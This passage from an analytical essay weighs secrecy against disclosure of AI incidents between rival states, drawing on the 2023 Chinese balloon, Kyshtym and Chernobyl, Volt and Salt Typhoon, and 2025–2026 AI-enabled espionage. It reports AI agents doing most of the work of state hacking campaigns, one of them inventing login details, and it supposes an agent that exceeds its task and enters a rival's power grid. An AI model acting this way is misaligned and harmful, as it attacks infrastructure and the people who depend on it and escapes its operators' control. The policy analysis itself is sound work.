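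Officials disagree about whether they meant to keep the balloon secret. According to a Bloomberg account, republished by The Business Standard as *From China to big sky*, the White House chose not to inform the public, and discretion mattered because of Blinken's trip. A former senior official later told NBC News that the plan had been to study the balloon, let it pass "and not ever tell anyone about it." Townhall, a conservative website, quotes that remark along with a denial from a senior Biden official, who said any secrecy was largely meant to protect methods for finding and tracking balloons.

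WFIN's *Biden admin held private talks with Beijing on Chinese spy balloon* carries a Fox News report on the State Department's internal record of Blinken's protest. According to the record, Blinken warned that public news of the balloon could have "profound implications for our relationship." Fox's sources were two Trump administration officials, who had a political motive to embarrass the Biden administration. If they described the record accurately, Blinken came close to explicitly proposing the silence that Carson's rivals keep tacitly. The Biden administration seems likely to have hoped for silence at least until the trip was over, but the claim that it meant to stay silent for good rests on anonymous sources whom others contradict.

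The government's own precautions helped to end the secrecy about the Chinese balloon. On February 1 the airport at Billings, Montana, stopped flights while the military readied fighters in case Biden ordered them to shoot, according to Cyprus Mail's *How China's balloon over America steered its way into spying history* (2023). Larry Mayer, a photographer for the Billings Gazette, heard vague reports of closed airspace and went to look. According to the Arizona Daily Star, he used a large telephoto lens to identify a glowing orb as a balloon. His paper published a photo the next afternoon, and the administration went public at 5:15 that day. One official told CNN that "people were just going to see" the balloon.

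Responding to an AI incident could reveal it in much the same way. If A's grid operator replaced every password in a week, hundreds of employees would wonder why. But the balloon was about 200 feet tall and a miner in Billings could see it through binoculars, so it is weak evidence that an intrusion would come to light if A quietly watched it without changing anything.

Earlier balloons had crossed American territory without any public fuss. In PBS's *Pentagon holds news briefing ahead of NATO secretary general visit*, the Pentagon's spokesman said that the military had not immediately identified four of them as Chinese surveillance balloons. Ignorance therefore explains at least some of the silence about those four flights, which might otherwise suggest that concealment used to work.

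The publicity led Blinken to postpone his visit hours before departure, and he did not go until June. According to the Bloomberg account, officials did not expect much from the talks and judged the visit not worth the political risk at home, where Republicans were calling Biden weak. Researchers at CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, think the prompt and unequivocal public attribution to China probably did more than the effects of the surveillance to produce calls for a military response. Both points support Carson's account of hawkish pressure. But Biden had asked for ways to shoot the balloon down before the public knew of it, so publicity was not the only source of pressure to use force.

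A fighter destroyed the balloon off South Carolina on February 4. Within hours, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call the Chinese defence minister, who refused to talk. China's defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere," according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Publicity may not have been the reason for the refusal, since the ministry complained about the shooting itself and Chinese officials had long been reluctant to use the hotline for anything sensitive. In 2009, the two sides took about a day to speak after Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship.

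Washington also did not use the exposure as fully as it could have. Some officials expected the incursion to speed up measures against China, but the State Department held back sanctions and export controls to limit the damage to relations, according to *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* (Martina, 2023). So a government can restrain itself even after an incident has become a national scandal. It may still face criticism at home for having kept quiet. At the Senate hearing, members of both parties complained about how the administration had shared information, and Senator Brian Schatz said that officials sometimes classify things because they are politically inconvenient.

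### Exposure without acknowledgement

Defenders of Carson can reply that secrecy does not have to last. Cormac and Aldrich argue that covert action was seldom plausibly deniable even during the Cold War, when some "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people. None of the governments behind these operations admitted to them. In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody would be able to prove British involvement, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be good evidence of it but ministers could still get away with a denial in Parliament. The targets often knew who was responsible, and President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

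Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability, and they think governments often find it useful because it lets them show resolve without inviting open war. They cite an episode in Syria in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces and the lack of acknowledgement helped to defuse a possible crisis. They also doubt that new media simply reveal the truth. Western news outlets kept respectfully reporting Moscow's denials despite ample evidence of Russian forces in Ukraine. A denial might be even easier to sustain after an AI incident, since few people can evaluate the technical evidence and a state can blame criminals or a malfunction.

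This is a good answer to the claim that covert action ends once outsiders can see it, but it is less helpful on whether rivals will cover for each other. Cormac and Aldrich mostly explain why the state behind an act refuses to admit it, whereas in Carson's account the victim must hold back too. China never admitted that the balloon was for spying, but Blinken still postponed his trip because Washington had publicly said that it was. Cormac and Aldrich also offer little independent evidence that open secrets prevent escalation, since they rely heavily on Carson's research for that claim. They concede that rumour and ambiguity can raise tension in the long run and make covert action harder to control.

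They also note that an unadmitted act sends a message only if the target can see and understand it. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not deter as intended. If an AI agent acts without its state's approval, the victim could make the opposite mistake and see a message where none was sent, taking the state's honest denial as a hint to keep quiet.

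Cormac and Aldrich's cases also provide little evidence about what happens when the exposure comes from the company that built the system and holds the records of what it did. If that company names a rival's intelligence service and its own government declines to comment, the rival may see the silence as restraint, or may equally think the government was happy to let the company make the accusation.

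## The view that silence is harmful and should give way to disclosure

A person can expect governments to succeed in hiding AI incidents and still think they should disclose them. Supporters of this view make four arguments for disclosure. The arguments address different kinds of secrecy, because a government can hide an incident from its rival, its own public, or both.

### Four arguments against silence

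Silence about an incident keeps others from fixing the same fault. Suppose B's agent got into A's power grid because it misunderstood the limits of its task. Other developers may be training agents with the same weakness, and other grids may have the same unguarded way in. If A and B keep quiet, those developers and grid operators will learn about the problem when it happens to them. This is an argument against both kinds of silence, because some of the people who need the information work in the rival state and others work for companies at home.

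An unpunished attacker may also try again, which is the moral hazard that Carson concedes. This deterrence argument mostly concerns silence towards the rival, because A can punish B without telling the public, for instance by disabling one of B's systems, though publicity would make it easier for allies to join in. If the agent went beyond its instructions without B's knowledge, B needs a warning more than a punishment.

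A hidden incident can also come out at a bad moment. Suppose B notices its agent in A's grid during a quiet year, withdraws it and tells nobody. Two years later, during a standoff over Taiwan, A's investigators find the traces. Preparation for an attack could plausibly explain both the intrusion and B's silence about it. If B had disclosed the incident at the time, A might have concluded long before the standoff that it was an accident. This risk comes mainly from hiding an incident from the rival. But even if both governments knew, the public may be angry about both the intrusion and the concealment if the press finds out during the standoff.

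The last argument for disclosure concerns only accountability to the public. Voters and legislators have to decide whether AI agents should run power grids and whether to fund weapons that choose their own targets. If officials hide AI failures, people will make these decisions based on a record that makes the systems look safer than they are. A private call to the rival state, however candid, would still leave the public uninformed.

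### The explosion at Kyshtym

Nuclear accidents are a good test of the learning argument because the United States and the Soviet Union both made plutonium for bombs, stored the waste in underground tanks, and told each other very little about what went wrong. The Soviet plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, kept its most radioactive waste in steel tanks. The waste generated heat, so the tanks needed constant water cooling, which failed in one of them. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes two explanations. A 2017 scientific paper attributes the failure to the temperature controls. The writer James Mahaffey says a pipe broke in 1956, and the engineers turned off the water to avoid digging up the tank, then forgot about it.

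The water in the tank boiled away, and on September 29, 1957, the dry residue exploded and threw off a 160-ton concrete lid. Most of the radioactive material fell within five kilometres, but the wind spread the rest across about 23,000 square kilometres. Thomas Rabl, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012, describes how the authorities made peasants slaughter their livestock and bury their crops. They also emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, home to over 11,000 people, without explaining why. The accident became known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the closed city at the plant was not on published maps. The Soviet government admitted to the accident only in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the state news agency said the accident had stayed secret so long because the plant was military.

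American intelligence heard about the explosion within eight months. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a news report from November 1977, dates the CIA's first report to May 23, 1958. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion, and the generally accepted version was that several score people had died. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file from the American nuclear regulator, reproduces some later reports. One from March 1959 mentions an unspecified accident after which a nearby town's food shops closed and its people "grew hysterical with fear." In another, from February 1961, an informant described contaminated villages that the authorities had burned down and an explosion at the Kyshtym plant in March 1958, but could not say whether the explosion had been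 nuclear or chemical.

The released CIA reports are mostly hearsay, disagree about the date and do not identify a waste tank as the cause, so they do not support Rabl's view that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture of the accident by 1960. The agency withheld 15 other documents and may have known more. But CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal memo, suggests that the agency still misunderstood the accident two decades later. By then Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile in Britain, had publicly blamed an explosion of stored waste. The memo called such an explosion "a scientifically incredible event" and described Medvedev's account as greatly exaggerated.

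### Why the CIA said nothing

According to Rabl, the CIA wanted to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State. The 1978 memo supports part of this. An advisory panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account of the accident to stop exaggerated press stories. The memo advised against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and radioactive waste, and the CIA might "get caught in the middle." It added that nobody was pressing the agency for a release. However, the memo explains the silence in 1978, and officials in 1958 may have had other reasons.

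The CIA gave different reasons to the Critical Mass Energy Project, a citizens' group that requested CIA files in 1977. It cited the rules on classified material, the protection of intelligence sources and methods, and individuals' privacy. These are standard legal grounds, though protecting sources was probably a real concern, because informants from a closed military district would have been easy to identify. Neither the memo nor the letter to the group mentions fear of escalation. The two governments seem to have kept the same secret for reasons unrelated to Carson's theory.

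The CIA's own account also probably would not have helped much. If the agency had taken the panel's advice in 1978, it would probably have told the public that Medvedev was wrong.

### What Hanford could have learned

The CIA was not the main obstacle to learning. In January 1978, Dale Myers of the US Energy Department told a congressman that the department had known about the accident for some time and had carefully reviewed the CIA's reports. Yet he wrote that the department, in its safety studies, had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. American visitors had asked Soviet officials about the rumours, and the officials had said they knew of no such incident. In 1979 a group of American scientists argued in the journal *Science* that a tank explosion was very unlikely, because engineers knew how to remove the heat. *Analysis of the alleged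 Kyshtym disaster*, a 1982 report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accepted that an area was contaminated but blamed general Soviet carelessness.

Understanding Society points out that the critics in *Science* assumed Soviet managers would apply what Soviet engineers knew. Medvedev had come much closer to the truth by working from published Soviet research on contaminated lakes and wildlife, but he could not prove his account because the necessary records were in Soviet files. The learning argument for disclosure therefore applies most strongly to the state where the fault occurred, since a rival that has only picked up rumours may have little to teach anyone.

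Hanford had a related hazard at the time. From 1953 until early 1958, its workers added ferrocyanide to the waste to make radioactive caesium sink to the bottom of the tanks. *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue*, by Cash, Meacham and colleagues, explains that ferrocyanide mixed with nitrates can explode if it is concentrated, dry and hotter than about 250°C. Between 1966 and 1976, operators deliberately heated some of this waste to as much as 125°C to evaporate water. They had no confirmed account of what had happened at Mayak, where nitrate waste had dried out and heated up through neglect.

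American officials were secretive about their own tanks too. *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (GAO, 1990), a report by Congress's audit office, says that an Energy Department laboratory concluded in 1984 that nobody knew enough to rule out a violent reaction. The department did not release the study until 1989. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman, 1990) reported that an internal investigation found staff and contractors had known since the 1970s that the tanks could explode but had not told their superiors. An executive at the main contractor denied any plot and said that safety reports had mentioned one hazard, hydrogen build-up, for years. After Moscow acknowledged the Kyshtym accident, the department's head of waste management visited the Soviet site and concluded that Hanford's waste was too cool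 to explode in the same way. American officials could have made that comparison decades earlier if the Soviet government had let them.

Nothing like Kyshtym happened at Hanford, however. After six years of study, Cash and colleagues concluded that decades of heat, radiation and alkaline conditions had destroyed almost all of the ferrocyanide. The deliberate heating had helped destroy it. Kyshtym shows that secrecy can keep engineers from taking a kind of accident seriously, but we cannot say that the secrecy led to a second explosion.

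The learning argument may be stronger for AI. The tanks at Mayak and Hanford were built separately and held different chemicals, whereas thousands of organisations may run copies of a single AI model. A flaw in the model is present in every copy, and a fix can reach them within days. But attackers can also use a published report to exploit the flaw before everyone has fixed it, and nobody could have used a report on a waste tank that way.

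### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow did not announce the accident for two days, and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said nothing about it in public until May 14. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* suggests that Gorbachev probably wanted to limit his personal responsibility and give the experts time to gain control. Gorbachev then used the embarrassment to push for a more open press, and articles in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, pointed out that the lack of information had encouraged harmful rumours.

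Countries downwind had lost time they could have used to check food and warn people. Five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

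The state responsible for an accident must report it if the accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. It must immediately tell the agency and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it is taking. It can give these later details in confidence, which restricts how others may use them. But the agency passes the first notice on to the other parties, so two governments cannot keep the accident itself secret.

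The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located," along with fuel plants, waste facilities and several other activities. It does not list nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside the list but are not required to.

A military waste tank appears to fall within the list, since the text makes no exception for it. But the convention would probably not have required Moscow to report Kyshtym, because the plume, which Mahaffey describes as about 300 kilometres long, came down inside the Soviet Union. The convention is meant to help neighbours protect themselves from fallout, not to warn distant countries that have similar tanks. An AI treaty on the same model would require B to report an agent that had strayed into A's grid. If the agent had wrecked only B's own grid, B could stay silent, even if developers in A were about to release an agent with the same fault.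 If the treaty also left out weapons, as the convention does, it would miss some of the incidents most likely to start a conflict.

### Open reporting or private notification

Advocates of disclosure disagree about who should be told. Those who want only private notification mostly want to prevent a clash, as in proposals for a US-China channel on AI incidents. A government can make a private call before its lawyers and press officers have agreed on a statement. It can also admit uncertainty, which is hard to do in public, and the other side can accept an explanation without domestic hawks calling it weak. Advocates can use private notification to answer the deterrence argument and most of the timing argument.

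Those who want open reporting do not trust governments to act on what they learn in private. The Kyshtym accident supports their distrust. The Energy Department had the CIA's reports and dismissed the possibility of a waste explosion, while an outsider got the main facts right using ecology papers. The department also ran waste tanks whose safety the accident called into question. *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews*, a 1989 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, accused the department of misrepresenting or ignoring its own data and called for an independent agency to manage the waste or, failing that, independent oversight. An AI ministry that also promotes its country's AI industry would have a similar conflict of interest.

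A government could combine these positions by calling its rival at once and publishing a technical account some weeks later, after developers have fixed the flaw, without naming the state involved. Engineers would learn most of what they need, but voters would still not know that a rival had been in their power grid.

Proposals from September 2026 show the need for speed most clearly. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders in Washington or Beijing might have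 only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with added protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control," since the two countries could otherwise use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. For incidents that happen anyway, Jiang proposes a military hotline. If one side's defensive AI responded automatically to something suspicious and the other side took the response for an attack, a caller could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

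Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines work this way. She says Chinese officials do not want to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If leaders really have only minutes, a hotline that nobody answers for days is useless, and they would have to rely mostly on red lines agreed beforehand. Even a prompt call helps only if the other side believes it, which is especially hard when an autonomous weapon misfires. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

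### The defenders' reply

People who favor silence can accept most of the above and still object that nuclear accidents are the wrong test. Kyshtym and Chernobyl were not attacks, so no foreign public had a reason to demand revenge when the news came out. If A announces that B's agent has been inside its power grid, hawks may push A's leaders into a response that neither government wants. The timing argument also depends on secrets coming out at the worst moment, but the Soviet pilots' part in the Korean War became public slowly, decades later, when it could do little harm.

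I find this reply persuasive against immediate public attribution of a hostile act, if Carson is right about hawks. It is much weaker against a private warning, and weaker still against publishing a technical fault without naming a culprit. It also does not answer the accountability argument, because although a closed briefing lets a few legislators outside the government judge the risk, voters still cannot.

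Comparing disclosed and concealed incidents would not settle the dispute, because governments choose what to disclose. They may publicise an incident when they think it safe, which would make disclosure look harmless, or when they already want a confrontation, which would make it look dangerous. Better evidence would come from incidents that a company or journalist exposed before either government had decided what to do. If leaders who had been restrained in private often escalated after such exposures, the defenders of silence would have a strong case. The Chinese balloon is a partial example, and its exposure led to a postponed trip but not to war. Experiments could also test whether people call for retaliation after an AI accident as readily as after a deliberate attack.

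To test the deterrence argument, researchers would need to compare how soon intruders came back after private protests and after public accusations. To test the learning argument, they would need to find faults that caused harm a second time because someone had hidden the first incident. Governments and AI companies hold most of these records, and they have the most reason to withhold the cases that would count most heavily against silence.

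## Have AI-enabled cyber operations been handled quietly?

Rival governments were hacking each other long before AI agents could help them, so cyber operations offer more evidence about official silence than stolen AI models or misfiring weapons do. But silence can help keep the peace only if exposing an operation would be dangerous, and researchers have found exposure less dangerous than many officials expected.

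### Why hacking has rarely led to fighting

Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, argue that hacking between states that are not already fighting is unlikely to escalate, because it is secret, does limited harm and is often more useful for gathering intelligence than for hurting anyone. This challenges the long-held view among officials and cyber experts that conflicts in cyberspace escalate easily. Lonergan and Lonergan also think that a leader who tries to escalate by hacking during a crisis will often fail, because the attackers need time, access and the right technical conditions, and rarely have all of these when the leader decides to act.

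Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, normally side with the pessimists, but they accept that cyber conflict had not yet led to conventional fighting. They review several explanations. Shawn Lonergan and Erica Borghard (later Erica Lonergan) called cyber capabilities "imperfect tools of escalation," partly because using one shows the victim which flaw to fix. In a large quantitative study, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that rivals mostly respond to minor incidents, and usually in kind. Joshua Rovner argues that states treat hacking as a contest between intelligence services, which has different rules from a military one. Another explanation, from an article on the security policy website War on the Rocks, is that states may hold back for fear of retaliation and gradually learn each other's limits.

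The war in Ukraine was an early test of these ideas. Erica Lonergan wrote in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022) that cyberattacks had played a negligible role there and that this should not have surprised anyone.

### Four ways hacking can affect a crisis

Healey and Jervis think that the calm depends on circumstances. They describe four mechanisms, of which only the first is stabilising.

- *Pressure release.* In relative peace, or when both sides badly want to limit a conflict, hacking gives a leader something to do other than use force. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He approved a disruption of Iranian computers instead, and Iran did not respond violently.
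- *Spark.* Hacking can itself cause a crisis. States go after targets that matter more and more to their victims, until somebody goes too far through recklessness or by mistake. Healey and Jervis see a steady build-up behind this. The US military's central cyber force grew from nobody in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018.
- *Pull out the big guns.* A crisis may begin over something else, such as territory, and make leaders willing to order riskier cyberattacks than they would in calmer times. The victims will also be less willing to shrug them off.
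- *Escalation inversion.* Once war looks likely anyway, each side has a reason to strike first. A cyberattack works best as a surprise, and the attacker may lose the chance if the victim fixes the flaw. Healey and Jervis compare this to the mobilisation timetables that hurried governments into the First World War.

AI could strengthen the fourth mechanism. If defenders use AI to find and repair flaws faster, an attack that a state is saving for a war will stop working sooner, and the state's commanders will feel more pressure to use it early. AI agents may also make the third mechanism more dangerous by letting a state attack many targets before the other side works out what is happening.

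Healey and Jervis also explain how secrecy can make a conflict worse. In 2018 Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to attack Iranian infrastructure and to steal and publish Iranian and Russian documents. Some later attacks by Iran or Russia may have been reprisals, but most American officials and members of Congress would not have known about the operations that provoked them. People who see only the attacks on their own side will tend to think the other side started it. Carson's theory concerns what happens when the public learns too much, but here the danger is that officials don't know what their own government has done.

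### Restraint from secrecy or from weak effects

Secrecy probably explains little of states' restraint so far. Researchers can count only exposed operations, and several of the most destructive ones were public. North Korea wrecked Sony's computers and disrupted Britain's health service, and Russia cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter. Healey and Jervis found no case of a state responding to another state's cyberattack with armed force.

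The attacks' weak effects are a simpler explanation. They killed few people, if any, and victims could usually repair the damage. The Iranian episode supports this, because Trump worried about the casualties from the airstrikes and chose an option that would cause none.

A survey by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider suggests another reason. They asked Americans about attacks that did the same damage, such as destroying a power plant, by different means. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force when the attack was a cyberattack. Neither secrecy nor weak effects can explain the difference, because respondents all knew about the attack and the damage was the same. If voters react the same way to real attacks, hawks would put less pressure on leaders after a cyberattack than Carson's theory assumes. But Healey and Jervis warn that a state may be more tempted to try a cyberattack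 if it expects Americans to take it lightly.

Secrecy may matter more in a crisis. Healey and Jervis think that if a major surprise cyberattack became public during one, leaders might have to respond forcefully. This fits Carson's account fairly well, but it is a forecast, since none of the exposed cyberattacks between major powers happened when they were on the brink of war.

The state behind an operation also has reasons to stay quiet after its victim has disclosed it. Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, point out that accused states typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility, but decline to comment or issue "non-denial denials." This avoids the escalatory risk of an open admission and keeps the state under suspicion, which may make rivals think it more capable and determined. The practice is close to Carson's open secrets, except that the state wants its rivals to suspect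 it.

Refusing to comment in order to look capable may work badly with AI agents. Suppose state B's agent strays into state A's power grid and B refuses to comment for this reason. A may conclude that B ordered the intrusion and is proud of it. B would gain a reputation for skill, but it would also be blamed for an attack it never intended.

### Volt Typhoon and the meeting in Geneva

Washington and Beijing have dealt with such accusations many times. Volt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a campaign of intrusions into American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. The intruders seem to want more than information. American officials publicly blamed Beijing in 2024 and warned that it was seeking a foothold from which its army could quickly do damage, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Says China 'Acknowledged Its Role in U.S.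 Infrastructure Hacks'*. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that Chinese officials had been blaming a criminal group.

American and Chinese officials met secretly in Geneva in December 2024. The Journal reported the following April that the Chinese side had linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. It described the Chinese official's remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, 2025), but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. According to WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025), Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought an official would probably admit to the intrusions, even in private, only on orders from the top of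 Xi Jinping's government.

The meeting and the remarks are plausible, but every account of the admission traces back to the Journal's unnamed sources. Headlines such as *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) overstate the evidence, since nobody reported that a Chinese official said outright that Beijing was responsible. A reader of Schneier's blog linked to an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which reported that the foreign ministry had called the Journal's story a distortion of facts.

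If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, Beijing was making a threat in private and in ambiguous terms. This fits Brown and Fazal's account better than Carson's, in which rivals keep quiet to reassure each other. Washington did not keep Beijing's secret either, since it had already publicized Volt Typhoon and somebody on the American side apparently told the Journal about the meeting within four months.

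### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon is a separate campaign that looks more like ordinary spying on a huge scale. The hackers targeted telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere, and the network of one U.S. state's Army National Guard. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the hackers may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. They also reportedly broke into the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance.

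The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration had planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign, then halted the plan. Officials worried that sanctions would derail the trade truce Trump and Xi had reached on October 30. Under the truce, Washington agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing agreed to hold off on new export licence requirements for rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need. Reuters relayed the story in *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) but could not immediately verify it.

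Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* reported that the Treasury declined to comment on the pause. A US official told the outlet that the administration wanted good trade relations without compromising on security. Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during economic negotiations.

The pause shows restraint over an intrusion that was already public. In Korea, Paul Nitze worried that publicity would lead hawks to widen the war, whereas the officials in the Salt Typhoon case reportedly worried about a trade deal. None of the reported explanations for the pause mentions the risk of a military crisis. A collapse of the trade truce could have worsened relations and made such a crisis somewhat more likely, but that risk is very different from the danger Carson describes.

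### "What they do, we do too"

In May 2026 Trump spoke openly about American and Chinese cyberattacks. On the flight home from a summit in Beijing, he told a reporter that he had raised cyberattacks and spying with Xi, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," he added. According to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026), Trump seemed to suggest that Xi had tacitly confirmed actions that lower-ranking Chinese officials routinely deny. The only evidence for this is Trump's account of a private conversation.

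Trump also said "we spy like hell on them, too," according to the raw transcript in Gigafact's *Donald Trump* (2026). But when the subject turned to Chinese code planted in American infrastructure, he replied, "well, you don't know that." He was therefore more willing to admit to American spying than to accept American agencies' public conclusions about Volt Typhoon.

CSIS called the comments unprecedented and a notable public concession for a sitting president. It also noted that the administration's new cyber strategy does not name China as a priority threat, although the intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment calls China the "most active and persistent cyber threat." Neither government's official summary of the summit mentioned cyberattacks.

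After President Trump admitted to hacking China, the two countries' leaders still planned to meet again in September. This suggests that acknowledgement is not dangerous in itself, but the evidence is weak because Trump spoke in general terms, after a friendly visit, and presented the admission as a reason not to be angry. China might have reacted very differently if he had named a particular operation that had done serious harm.

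### China's accusations

Beijing also accuses Washington in public. In October 2025, the month of the trade truce, the Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency had infiltrated China's National Time Service Center. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, raised the case again in August 2026, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the Global Times. Lin said that Washington had never responded and that the agency had planted tools that could disrupt the centre, which is much the same charge as Washington makes over Volt Typhoon.

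Feng also reported that the Asian Winter Games in Harbin had faced more than 270,000 cyberattacks from abroad in 2025. The Chinese security company 360 said its tracing had pointed to an NSA unit and to particular people in it. An unnamed expert told the paper that a group called NightEagle had stolen emails from one Chinese organisation for nearly a year, and had begun targeting companies that use large AI models as that industry grew. The expert said the activity came from the United States. The article includes almost nothing that readers could use to check these claims, so they are better evidence that Beijing makes such accusations than that each one is true.

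Chinese officials can also be careful about making accusations. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He may have had no such attack to report, or may have chosen not to report one.

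Both governments, then, expose some of the other's operations and usually deny or ignore accusations about their own. Carson's rivals covered for each other.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

A company, Anthropic, made the first well-documented accusation that a state had used AI to run most of an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company noticed suspicious use of its Claude model in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it had identified, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities it did not name. It told the public on November 13.

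The hackers targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

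Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said it published the case to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences.

Authorities knew about the campaign for weeks before the public did, and Trump and Xi agreed to their truce during those weeks. Anthropic then made the campaign public and named China, and its account does not mention any official asking it to wait or to leave out China's name.

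The governments themselves did keep quiet. Axios wrote in December 2025 that the Trump administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese cyberattacks on government agencies, citing the Anthropic case as one example. Beijing routinely denies such allegations. But Anthropic, a private company, had named the culprit, and the details were available online.

### AI-enabled operations in 2026

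The next well-documented case was in Taiwan. An Israeli security firm, Dream, described an operation in early July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents attacked the Taiwanese government for four days. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Financial Times reported the findings in mid-August.

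Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems, but it did not say who was responsible and reported no disruption. Lee, a technology and geopolitics specialist, treats the operation as part of China's campaign against the island. The ministry may have been cautious because it feared China or because it doubted the evidence. Dream could not determine which AI model the attackers had used, so, unlike in the Claude case, there was no developer to ask for records.

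Taiwan is open about Chinese hacking in general. Its National Security Bureau publishes the number of intrusion attempts against government networks, which averaged 2.63 million a day in 2025. Lee visited in July and found people mentioning the previous year's figure, 2.4 million, without much alarm. Being used to the attacks may restrain people's reactions as well as keeping the attacks secret would.

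More disclosures followed in the late summer. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other models that anyone can download for some of the work. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), Google disclosed that Chinese hackers were putting AI on networks they had breached, which helped them stay hidden.

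Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the link to Russia as suspected. Anthropic again said it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. In the same report, it accused Chinese AI firms of distillation.

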